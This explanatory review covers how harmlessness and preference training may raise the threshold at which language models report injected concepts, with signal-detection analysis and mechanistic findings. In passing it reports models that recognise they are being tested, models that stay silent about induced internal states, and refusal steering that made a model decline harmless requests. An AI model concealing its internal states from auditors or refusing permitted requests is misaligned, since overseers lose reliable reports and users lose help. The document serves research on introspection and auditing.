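# How harmlessness training shifts the threshold at which models report unusual internal states

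## What models are asked to report and how harmlessness training works

Large language models can answer questions about themselves, including what is happening inside the network as it produces the answer. Researchers call these answers self-reports. Most are weak evidence, because a model can imitate the many human descriptions of inner life in its training text. In a stricter test, researchers introduce a known disturbance into the network and check whether the answer changes to match. Some models pass this test some of the time, and how often they pass depends partly on post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. One part of post-training, harmlessness training, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid unsafe or inappropriate claims. It may also make the model less likely to report that anything unusual is happening inside it.

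In one trial from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the concept "ocean" into the running computation of a Claude model, made by the AI company Anthropic, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept clearly reached the output, but it is unclear whether anything in the network registered it as out of place. Perhaps nothing did, and the word merely leaked into the answer. Or perhaps one part of the network registered it, and another part, shaped by training, still produced a denial. In the first case the model needs better detection, but in the second it needs only a lower threshold for reporting. Lindsey counts the trial as a failure but allows that a "refusal impulse" may have masked working introspection.

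### Three kinds of report, and who wants them

In the ocean trial, the model was asked for an anomaly report, a statement that something in its own processing is out of place. Models can also report uncertainty, when they do not know an answer or have little confidence in it, and internal conflict, when two aims or values call for incompatible responses, as when answering a request would help the user but also looks risky.

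Developers would use such reports for debugging. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which extended Lindsey's experiment to openly available models, mentions diagnosing unexpected tool use and distribution shift, where inputs differ from the training data. Reports of uncertainty have the most obvious everyday use, but here too a model's answer can fail to reflect its internal signal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a pattern in a model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) that perfectly separated invented entities, such as "Norlandia", from real ones. The model still made things up about the invented ones, and deleting the pattern did not change its predictions.

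Auditors want to know about internal states that a model does not volunteer, such as evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 uses interpretability tools to inspect internal states, whether or not the model voices them. The audit scored test awareness as tied to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, though cheema finds the wording of that result confusing. Outsiders mostly lack such tools but can ask the model, which is useful only if its answer is informative.

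Work on model welfare, which considers whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight, relies even more heavily on self-reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes its pre-release tests, scores transcripts for internal conflict, defined as "tension between mutually incompatible beliefs, drives, or values". It also counts answer reversions during training, where the model commits to an answer and then changes it. Highly uncertain responses with repeated reversions were three to five times as likely to express distress. An observer can identify these signs from the transcript without questioning the model. In interviews, 93.9% of Mythos 5.1's responses included the caveat that it might answer positively only because of its training, and 89.8% included the caveat that it lacks strong introspective abilities. Anthropic thinks these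 caveats may come from discussions of the problem in the training data and does not interpret them as advanced self-awareness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the welfare assessment of the successor model.

There is also evidence that models can stay silent about an internal state. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers induced a "pain state" that changed a model's behaviour and that they could still decode at the point where the answer forms. The model could learn to name the state without error. But when the researchers simply asked, it reported the state no more often than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, so a welfare assessor who relied on interviews would have missed it.

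### The stages of training

Developers build a chat model in stages. Outsiders can inspect each stage of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data, the code and saved copies of the model (checkpoints) from the whole process. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter stages follow. The first uses 100 billion tokens that favour mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the second trains the model to handle longer documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no settled role as an assistant. However, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included some instruction data in the middle stage, so comparing the model before and after assistant training does not cleanly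 isolate the effect of that training.

Post-training then has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Studies of self-report usually use direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before this step. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens those that earn a reward, for example for solving a mathematics problem correctly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million example answers for the first step and 150 thousand preference pairs for the second.

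Harmlessness examples are mixed in with the chat, mathematics and coding data rather than trained in a separate step. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the example answers and 2,203 of the preference pairs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured the effect on twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.9% in the finished Instruct model, which answers directly, and to 7.6% in the finished Think model, which reasons at length first. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. Neither finished model was as safe as the Instruct branch had been after supervised fine-tuning alone.

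In the Olmo 3 Instruct branch, the model had already learned to refuse before the DPO step, and DPO made it slightly less likely to do so. If a model's self-reports change at the DPO step, refusal training may therefore not be the cause. Preference optimization and harmlessness training overlap, but they are too different for one to be used as a proxy for the other.

Another way to isolate the effect of harmlessness training is to compare a released model with its helpful-only variant, a version trained to assist and not to refuse. Developers make these variants mainly to test what a model could do if misused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports using a "helpful-only variant with reduced safety training" to test how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variants are useful for studying self-reports because they share a base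 model with the released versions. Lindsey used them for this purpose, but notes that their post-training puts less emphasis on honesty as well as on harmlessness, so a difference between the two versions could come from either change.

### How concept injection works

A transformer, the usual design of a language model, processes each token through a stack of layers. Every token has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token itself. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own contribution, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space of numbers. A researcher who knows the direction for a concept can add it to the stream and so push the model towards that concept:

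$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the stream at a chosen layer, $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction, called a steering vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Concept injection means steering a model and asking it whether it notices.

To make the vectors, Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by each of 50 random words. For each word, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model's reply and subtracted the average for other words, which leaves mostly what is particular to the concept. A second method contrasts two prompts that differ in a single respect. Subtracting the activations for ordinary text from those for text in capitals gave an "all caps" vector, and a model with this vector added to its activations described something like loudness or shouting.

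In the prompt, a researcher then tells the model that they have access to its internals, can inject "thoughts" into its "mind", and will do so on half the trials. The researcher asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so ..." The injection starts just before the question and continues through the answer. If the injection is weak, the model denies detecting a thought. If it is very strong, it causes what researchers call "brain damage", in which the concept takes over the answer or the text turns to gibberish. Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in Lindsey's set, did best when the injection was about two thirds of the way up the layers, but even there it succeeded on only about 20% of trials.

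Control trials use the same words with no injection. The false-alarm rate is the share of control trials on which the model says yes, and the hit rate is the share of injected trials on which it reports something. False alarms can be very rare. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which applied the method to models that also process images, one model reported an injection on three of 972 control trials.

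Rare false alarms do not show that a model detects the injection, because the injection might push it towards "yes" whatever the question. Experimenters therefore inject the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. Lindsey found no increase in yes answers to such questions in Opus 4.1. By contrast, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked small open models questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?", found that injection made them more likely to answer yes in general, and abandoned the yes-or-no format for them.

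A second language model grades the answers. For a full success, Lindsey required an answer to be coherent, affirm an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also scores detection separately from naming. Its grading instructions count an answer such as "I do not have thoughts or mental states, so I cannot detect injected thoughts" as a no. The hit rate alone therefore cannot distinguish a model that looked and found nothing from one that recites a stock denial.

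### What would count as introspection

Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: it depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: that influence runs inside the network, and not through words the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the network represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not merely turn an urge to say "ocean" into the word "ocean".

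Injection mainly tests grounding, because the experimenter changes the state and checks whether the answer changes with it. If the state is not changed, a report can be accurate without depending on it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses the term "causal bypass" for a report that follows a signal correlated with the state rather than the state itself, and finds that ordinary fine-tuning on introspective tasks produces such reports. The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. A tendency to say "ocean" does not by itself produce a "yes", so some further step must lie between them.

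All four apply to a model's verbal reports. Lindsey grants that a model could in principle introspect without showing it, and such a model would fail the test.

### The refusal direction

If training can suppress a report, some mechanism in the network should be responsible, and refusal is the obvious candidate. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared average activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models and found a single direction in each that controlled refusal. When they added this direction, models refused harmless requests. One wouldn't list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

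Researchers have since used refusal ablation, the removal of the refusal direction, as a way to measure what refusal affects. They ask the original model and a copy without the direction the same questions, and treat any difference in the answers as a clue to what depended on refusal. This comparison needs a control, because deleting any direction may disturb a network. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested whether models disown text that an attacker has written in their name, and compared removing the refusal direction with removing random ones. Removing random directions barely changed the result in Gemma-3-27B, but in Qwen3-14B removing a random direction changed it about as much as removing the refusal direction did.

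### The hypothesis and its rivals

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* proposes that refusal behaviour suppresses detection reports by teaching models to deny having thoughts or internal states. The general hypothesis is that harmlessness training raises the threshold of internal evidence a model needs before it reports a disturbance. If so, the model should report fewer real disturbances and raise fewer false alarms, while its underlying sensitivity, its ability to tell disturbed trials from undisturbed ones, should stay the same.

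One rival explanation is that training damages detection itself. The network would then carry less usable information about the disturbance, and encouraging the model to report would not restore the lost hits. The other is that post-training creates usable detection. On this view, a base model says yes about as often without an injection as with one, so its readiness to report is just noise. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides evidence for both this view and suppression: discrimination in its Olmo model first appeared with DPO, while refusal ablation in another model raised the hit rate. These findings are compatible, because preference optimization could create a detector whose output refusal training partly hides.

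Harmlessness training may also have little to do with these denials. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of an injection in a model's middle layers that dropped sharply in the last ones, and offered three explanations without testing any of them directly. Post-training may penalize unusual claims about the self, the model may have absorbed in pretraining a picture of AI assistants that leaves out introspection, or the question may be so unlike anything in the training data that the model falls back on a cautious no. In the last two cases, the denials might well remain even if a developer removed every refusal example from post-training.

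## Telling a raised threshold from weaker detection

A lower hit rate after harmlessness training could come from either a raised threshold or weaker detection. Psychologists have long had the same problem with human observers. In a 1958 study, people appeared to need a stronger stimulus to report a swear word than a neutral word. They may have perceived swear words less well, or they may have waited until they were surer because it is more embarrassing to report a swear word by mistake. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, use this example to introduce signal detection theory, which separates the two explanations by using false alarms as well as hits.

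### Evidence and thresholds

In signal detection theory, each trial gives the observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. The observer says yes if the evidence exceeds a threshold, or criterion, and no otherwise. In a concept injection experiment, the signal is the injection, and the evidence is whatever in the model's activations bears on whether a concept was injected.

Control trials usually produce little evidence, but occasionally one produces a lot. Injected trials produce more on average, but some concepts produce very little. If a researcher could plot the evidence from many trials, the control trials would form one bell curve and the injected trials another, further to the right. The curves would overlap, so any threshold would produce some errors. An injected trial above the threshold is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A control trial above the threshold is a false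 alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection.

Raising the threshold reduces both hits and false alarms, because the curves stay where they are and less of each lies above the threshold. Weaker detection moves the curves closer together, so the model can keep its hit rate only by producing more false alarms.

Researchers calculate the threshold and the distance between the curves from the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

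$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. If 84% of the curve lies below a point, that point is about one standard deviation above the mean, so $z(0.84)$ is about 1. In the same way, $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, and a value of 0 means the observer cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart. The criterion, $c$, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the threshold. A positive $c$ means the observer leans towards no. Both formulas assume the curves are normal and equally wide.

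A model that says yes on every trial has a perfect hit rate, but its $d'$ is 0 because it also raises a false alarm on every control trial. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) asked eight open models whether their own computation had changed. To account for false alarms, it compared altered runs with unaltered "sham" runs.

### Why hits minus false alarms can mislead

A common way to combine the two rates is to subtract one from the other. The three invented models below show the problem with this.

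| Model | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 54.7 points |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 22.7% | 1.2% | 21.4 points |
| C | 0.54 | 0 | 60.7% | 39.3% | 21.4 points |

Models A and B detect injections equally well, but B has a higher threshold for answering yes. For model B, $z(0.227)$ is −0.75 and $z(0.012)$ is −2.25, so $d'$ is −0.75 + 2.25 = 1.5, the same as for A. Model C has the same threshold as A but much weaker detection. If a developer trains model A to be harmless and finds that hits minus false alarms has fallen from 55 points to 21, the result could be either B or C, because both have that score.

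A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the difference by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from very high to very low. Models A and B are at different points on the same curve, while C is on a lower curve, nearer the diagonal line that represents guessing. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a random injected trial produces more evidence than a random control trial. It is 0.86 for A and B, 0.65 for C, and 0.5 for guessing.

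The difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can also hide a change in threshold, since a model that leans towards yes can have the same score as one that leans equally far towards no. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion*, found such a pair on a test of when to use a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), which carries the same information as that difference. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

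Eyewitness researchers once made this mistake. They believed that witnesses could tell guilty suspects from innocent ones better when they saw the suspects one at a time, but their measure mixed accuracy with willingness to choose. In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) simulated memory experiments in which two conditions differed only in threshold. Hits minus false alarms often showed a difference in sensitivity that did not exist. In earlier simulations of the same kind, this false result appeared more often as the number of trials grew, up to 100% of the time. A drop in hits minus false alarms after training could therefore replicate every time even if detection had not weakened.

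### What breaks the estimates

Calculating $d'$ and $c$ is better than subtracting the rates, but several problems make this difficult in injection experiments. The most common is a false-alarm rate of zero. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen model raised no false alarms in 30 control trials and a Llama model raised none in 50. Since $z(0)$ is minus infinity, $d'$ would be infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count of each of the four outcomes, which turns zero false alarms in $N$ control trials into a rate of $0.5/(N+1)$, or 1.6% for 30 trials and 1.0% for 50.

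The corrected rate depends on how many control trials the researcher ran. With a hit rate of 40% and no false alarms, $d'$ is 1.9 after 30 control trials, 2.1 after 50 and 3.0 after 1,000. Thirty control trials without a false alarm are also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. For model B in the table, one false alarm in 30 trials instead of none would cut the estimate of $d'$ from about 1.4 to 0.9.

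Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, tested this correction in simulations. The correction did better than the main alternative, which replaces a rate of zero with $1/(2N)$, but it always underestimated $d'$, and the error grew as the threshold moved away from neutral. So the correction can make a more cautious model look less sensitive, even though the theory is supposed to separate caution from sensitivity.

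Ceiling effects cause a related problem. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) asked six models whether a word had come from the user or from the model itself. When the word was still in the conversation just above, every model recognised its own words every time. The corrected hit rate was about 0.997 for all six, so any difference in $d'$ or $c$ between models came only from false alarms. Ranjan and colleagues warn that $d'$ and $c$ cannot separate sensitivity from bias in this case.

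Many injection experiments have the opposite problem, where false alarms stay at zero and only the hit rate can change. If the hit rate falls after training, the formulas will always show both a lower $d'$ and a higher $c$, whether training weakened detection, raised the threshold, or did both. A researcher has to find conditions in which the model raises at least some false alarms, for example by encouraging it to report weak suspicions.

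The two curves may also differ in width. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested Gemma3-27B on 500 concepts, 100 times each. The model often reported garlic and thunderstorms but never reported pillows or irony. In total, it never reported 63 of the concepts and reported 55 others at least 90% of the time. The evidence therefore probably varies much more on injected trials than on control trials.

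Suppose the injected curve is twice as wide as the control curve and its peak is 1.5 control standard deviations higher. With a threshold halfway between the peaks, the hit rate is 65%, the false-alarm rate is 23%, and the formula gives a $d'$ of 1.1. If the threshold rises until false alarms fall to 1.2%, the hit rate drops to 35% but $d'$ rises to 1.9. The more cautious model looks better at detection even though only its threshold has changed. If harmlessness training raised the threshold and also damaged detection, the two effects on $d'$ could cancel, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that detection was intact.

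Levi and colleagues recommend a measure that allows for the difference in width:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;[\,z(H) - s\,z(F)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the width of the control curve divided by the width of the injected curve. In the example $s$ is 0.5, and $d_a$ is 0.95 at both thresholds. A single pair of rates is not enough to estimate $s$, so calculating $d_a$ requires data from several thresholds.

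No formula can replace unrelated control questions, which check whether altering the model's internal state makes it more likely to answer yes in general. That bias would raise hits but not false alarms on clean trials, so $d'$ could be well above zero even if the model had detected nothing.

### Moving the threshold on purpose

If models behave like human observers, a researcher should be able to shift the threshold without changing sensitivity. In experiments on people, researchers do this with payoffs, such as a fine for each false alarm. For models, a convenient substitute could be temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. One test of this idea ran 168,000 trials in which three open models answered factual questions at seven temperatures. Correct answers counted as signal trials and wrong answers as noise trials. The evidence in each trial was the average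 log-probability of the words in the answer, a rough measure of the model's confidence.

Temperature shifted the threshold steadily, but it also changed sensitivity. At higher temperatures, confidence separated correct from wrong answers better in all three models, even though they got fewer questions right. This is probably because temperature changes the answer itself. It is like telling a listener in a hearing test to be more careful while also changing the tone they are listening for.

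However, the automated scoring of these data was faulty. *Do LLMs Know What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) reused the trials, added a fourth model, and found that the scorer often missed correct answers inside longer sentences. It had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the scoring was partly repaired, confidence stayed about equally informative across a narrower range of temperatures in the three instruction-tuned models. Only the base model, Llama-3-8B-Base, still showed a large change. Cacioli used a different measure this time, so the new analysis does not directly refute the old one, but the claim that temperature changes sensitivity now looks secure for only one of the four models.

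The reanalysis also changed the estimates of the curves' widths. The first analysis had found that correct answers were more variable than wrong ones in every model. With corrected labels and different binning, this held for Llama-3-8B-Instruct ($s$ = 0.91) but reversed for the base model ($s$ = 1.18). Comparing these two models with ordinary $d'$ would introduce errors in opposite directions, which complicates any study of how post-training changes a base model.

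Signal detection theory is usable for language models, but a researcher has to measure sensitivity at every setting rather than assume it is constant. The researcher also has to check that the grading is accurate. If harmlessness training makes a model's answers longer or more hedged, and the grader misreads them, the hit rate could fall with no change in the model's threshold or its detection.

Temperature is a poor way to move the threshold for a yes-or-no report, because raising it pushes every probability towards one half. A model that says yes on 10% of injected trials and 1% of control trials would, at twice the temperature, say yes on about 25% and 9%. It would say yes more often, but its $d'$ would fall from 1.0 to 0.7.

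Stating the stakes in the prompt works better, at least in larger models. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on simple two-way judgements, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative. Some prompts warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. All three models became more reluctant to give the risky answer, and GPT-5 did so in every task. $d'$ showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions were in GPT-5, where $d'$ differed by as much as 41% between prompts, so this method still needs to be checked for changes in $d'$.

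Dong and colleagues used models' internal activations to move the threshold. They asked models whether a tool would help in a physical situation, such as whether a humidifier would help in a very dry room, and used a fixed rule to score how much it would help. They then found a direction in each model's activations that separated its yes answers from its no answers, added it to push the model towards yes, and trained an ordinary copy of the model to imitate the result. The threshold moved towards yes in all four models they trained this way, though in one the change fell just short of significance. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of them, and in two the data ruled out all but a small change.

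This shows that training can shift a model's threshold while leaving its detection roughly unchanged, but it does not show that harmlessness training does so. When Dong and colleagues steered three models and removed the part of the steering that lay along the refusal direction and two other directions, over two thirds of the effect remained. Reluctance to say yes in those models was therefore mostly something other than refusal. A model's threshold on the tool questions also did not predict its threshold on three of four other tests. A model that refuses too many harmless requests may therefore have an ordinary threshold for reporting an injected concept, so researchers need to measure that threshold directly.

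### Measurements that would settle a case

The first requirement is a large number of control trials. For a cautious model such as B in the table, 100 trials of each kind would give a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.7 on $d'$, and 1,000 of each would reduce it to about 0.2. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so extra control trials help more than extra injections. Ferrara estimated that 32 items would give an interval about 1.2 units wide, which is more than the gap between models A and C. Servajean and Servajean used 10,000 to 20,000 trials for each estimate.

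A claim that training left detection unchanged also needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference larger than a chosen margin. A non-significant result is not enough, because a small experiment can easily miss a large difference. Ferrara used an equivalence test on 11,216 paired trials and ruled out an average advantage over guessing of 0.15 percentage points of AUROC or more for the models.

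Graded confidence gives more information than a yes or a no. If a model rates its confidence from 1 to 6, a researcher can count only a 6 as a yes, then a 5 or a 6, and so on, which yields five points on the ROC curve and an estimate of $s$. Graded confidence can also reveal detection that yes-or-no answers miss. In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer on every trial, so its answers showed no detection. But it was less confident in the answer when its computation had been altered, and its confidence separated altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. That is weak detection, about the level of model C. Models asked for a number from 0 to 100 mostly pick a few round ones, but researchers with access to the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can use those as a finer scale.

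Researchers can get more points on the curve by changing the base rate or the payoffs. Lindsey's prompt states that half the trials contain an injection. They could change this to one in ten or nine in ten and inject at that rate, or they could penalize misses or false alarms. They would run every version on the model before and after harmlessness training. If all the points fall on one curve, training has moved the threshold. If the points from after training fall on a lower curve, detection has got worse.

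Finally, the question needs a reversed version, because a model may just be biased toward answering "no". Dong and colleagues asked 16 models both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. In four of them, most of the apparent caution was a bias toward answering "no", while the other twelve were cautious under both wordings. In an injection experiment, researchers could ask, "Is your processing free of injected thoughts?" A model biased toward "no" would then report more injections than under the original wording, while a model with a high threshold for reporting would still report few.

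## How an internal disturbance becomes a yes or a no

Hit rates and false-alarm rates can show that a model's threshold has moved, but not what sets it inside the network. To find that out, researchers trace an injection's effect through the layers and interfere with it along the way. The most detailed account so far is of Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. This model answers no by default and says yes only when an injection switches off enough of the mechanism behind that default.

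### The default No in Gemma3-27B

Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. To find which parts matter, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* injected concepts at layer 37 and then replaced the output of each later part, one at a time, with its average from runs without an injection. The MLP in layer 45 mattered most. Replacing its output cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only part whose output, when copied from an injected run into an undisturbed one, made the model report an injection significantly more often. Replacing the output of whole attention layers changed very little.

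An MLP's output is a list of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, so the researchers used transcoders. These are separately trained substitutes for the MLPs that break the MLPs' computation into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. The researchers ranked the features by how strongly each pushed the answer towards No rather than Yes, and called the top 200 "gates". In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate, in layer 45, activates just before an emphatic no, as in "a resounding NO".

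This gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it, so a graph of activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V centered on zero. The gate's activity therefore tracks the size of the disturbance regardless of its direction.

The researchers then reset the gates in injected runs to the values they have without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates in undisturbed runs to the lower values from injected runs, the model reported a non-existent injection on up to 25.1% of trials.

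In the paper, the first intervention, "ablating" the gates, means restoring their undisturbed values. Those values are high and the gates promote No, so this restores the default No and detection falls. The term is easy to misread because ablation usually means deleting something, and deleting a feature that promotes No should produce more yes answers.

Resetting the 200 features that pushed hardest towards Yes left detection about the same, and copying them into undisturbed runs produced almost no yes answers. In this model, a yes seems to come mainly from a weaker push towards No.

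A single transcoder feature cannot produce an upside-down V by itself, so something else must lower the gates' activity. The researchers looked in earlier layers for features that become steadily more active as the injection gets stronger and that reduce the gates' activity. They found hundreds of thousands of these "evidence carriers", with the largest concentration in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal phrases and become active for many concepts. When the researchers reset all the carriers that feed the top gate, its activity roughly doubled. Resetting features with only weak links to the gate had almost no effect.

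No small group of carriers is essential. The researchers had to reset about 441,000 carriers to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, while resetting fewer than 200 gates lowered it slightly more. Many weak signals therefore feed into a few features that largely determine the answer.

The carriers may supply the evidence of a disturbance while the gates set the threshold for reporting it. If so, the more active the gates are at rest, the more evidence it should take to switch them off. Resetting the gates in an injected run doesn't test this directly, because it blocks the evidence rather than raising the amount required. A direct test would lower the gates by the same amount in injected and control trials and check whether hits and false alarms rise together. The researchers have done half of such a test by lowering the gates in undisturbed runs. This produced false alarms, which fits the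 idea.

The top gate's activity alone is also a poor predictor of the model's answer. Its correlation with the detection rate across concepts is only −0.23. Carriers lower the gate's activity even for "monuments", a concept the model never reports, though they lower it less than for concepts the model often reports.

### A learned default that is not refusal

The most important comparison for harmlessness training is between the base Gemma3-27B model, the chat model, and a copy of the chat model with its refusal direction removed. In the base model, the top gate responds much more weakly to injection, and replacing the output of any single layer makes no meaningful difference. In the chat model, the upside-down V is prominent. In the copy without the refusal direction, the V is still there, and layer 45 still matters most. Two other high-ranking gates show the same pattern.

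Models therefore learn the default No, mostly during post-training and probably in the preference-optimization step. It is distinct from the refusal mechanism, because it persists when that mechanism is removed.

The researchers used transcoders trained on the chat model for all three versions, which weakens this comparison. The base model could have its own gates that these transcoders describe badly. However, the researchers also found nothing in the base model with the layer-by-layer test, which does not use transcoders.

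Removing refusal raises the hit rate, so refusal still affects the answer somehow. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that some carriers were less closely related to detection in the copy without refusal, and suggests that this copy may be using other evidence. However, the direction that best separates the concepts the model often reports from those it rarely reports is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine −0.09), so refusal has little to do with which concepts the model notices.

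This makes it less likely that a model denies an injection for the same reason that it declines to explain how to make a weapon, which is the simplest version of the hypothesis. Harmlessness training may still have played a role, because the gates' ability to work without the refusal direction doesn't show which training examples produced them. Examples of refusals and denials may have helped to form a general habit of answering no, which then no longer depended on refusal.

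### Gate heads and router heads in three model families

The evidence from Gemma3-27B depends on transcoders, which only approximate the network, and on a second language model to grade the answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used neither. They showed a model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to answer with the label of the affected word or with "none". They took the allowed answer that the model scored highest as its first token, so there was no free text to grade and the answer could not be influenced by text the model had already written.

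Zou and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. On injected trials, the models named the right position out of ten 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures are for favourable cases, because the researchers had searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located best.

Zou and colleagues studied attention heads rather than MLP features. Attention heads are units within an attention layer that each copy information from selected earlier tokens. Zou and colleagues trained a selector to pick the 32 heads in the middle layers that had the most influence on whether the model reported any position at all. These "gate heads" make up about 3 to 4% of the heads in each model. Resetting their outputs to the undisturbed values made the models answer "none" on most injected trials. Replacing their outputs with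 those from an injected run made the models report injections that had not happened.

| Model | "None" on injected trials | "None" after resetting gate heads | False alarms on clean trials | False alarms after giving gate heads injected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

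In a later layer, one or two "router heads" help choose which position the model names. To separate their role from that of the gate heads, Zou and colleagues took a run with no injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word on 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word on only 3 to 5%.

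The gate heads could also block a report when the router heads carried the location of the injection. With the gate heads reset and the router heads still receiving injected outputs, the models answered "none" on 54 to 76% of trials, compared with 24 to 38% in ordinary injected runs. A network can therefore carry the location of a disturbance into its later layers and still answer "none". The two groups of heads are not fully separate in function, because resetting the router heads also made "none" somewhat more common.

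The task probably explains why attention matters here but hardly mattered in Gemma3-27B. In the Gemma3-27B experiment, the injection continues through the answer, so the disturbance is already present at the token where the model decides. In the ten-word task, the disturbance is at an earlier word, and only attention can carry it to the token where the model answers. Gate heads might carry the evidence and MLP gates might then turn it into a yes or a no, but nobody has tested both in the same model. Zou and colleagues did not test any base models, so their results do not show whether post-training creates gate heads.

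The ten-word task also shows how much depends on the question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reported that injections pulled Llama-3.1-8B towards yes in general, and this pull explained their whole effect on the yes-or-no question about injections. The shift towards yes on that question differed from the shift on unrelated questions by an average of −0.006 logits (a logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token), which is indistinguishable from zero. On that evidence alone, the model cannot detect injections. But a general pull towards yes can hide the signal in a yes-or-no question, and it does not affect which of ten words a model names. The question may not be the only reason the results differ, because the two experiments also injected different vectors in different ways.

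### Why some disturbances get through

A model can report the vector for garlic every time and the one for pillows never. Whether it reports a vector depends much more on the vector's direction than on its length. In Gemma3-27B, longer vectors were if anything slightly less likely to produce a report. The direction that best separates reported from unreported concepts seems to run from "confused" and "ambiguous" to "facts" and "knowledge".

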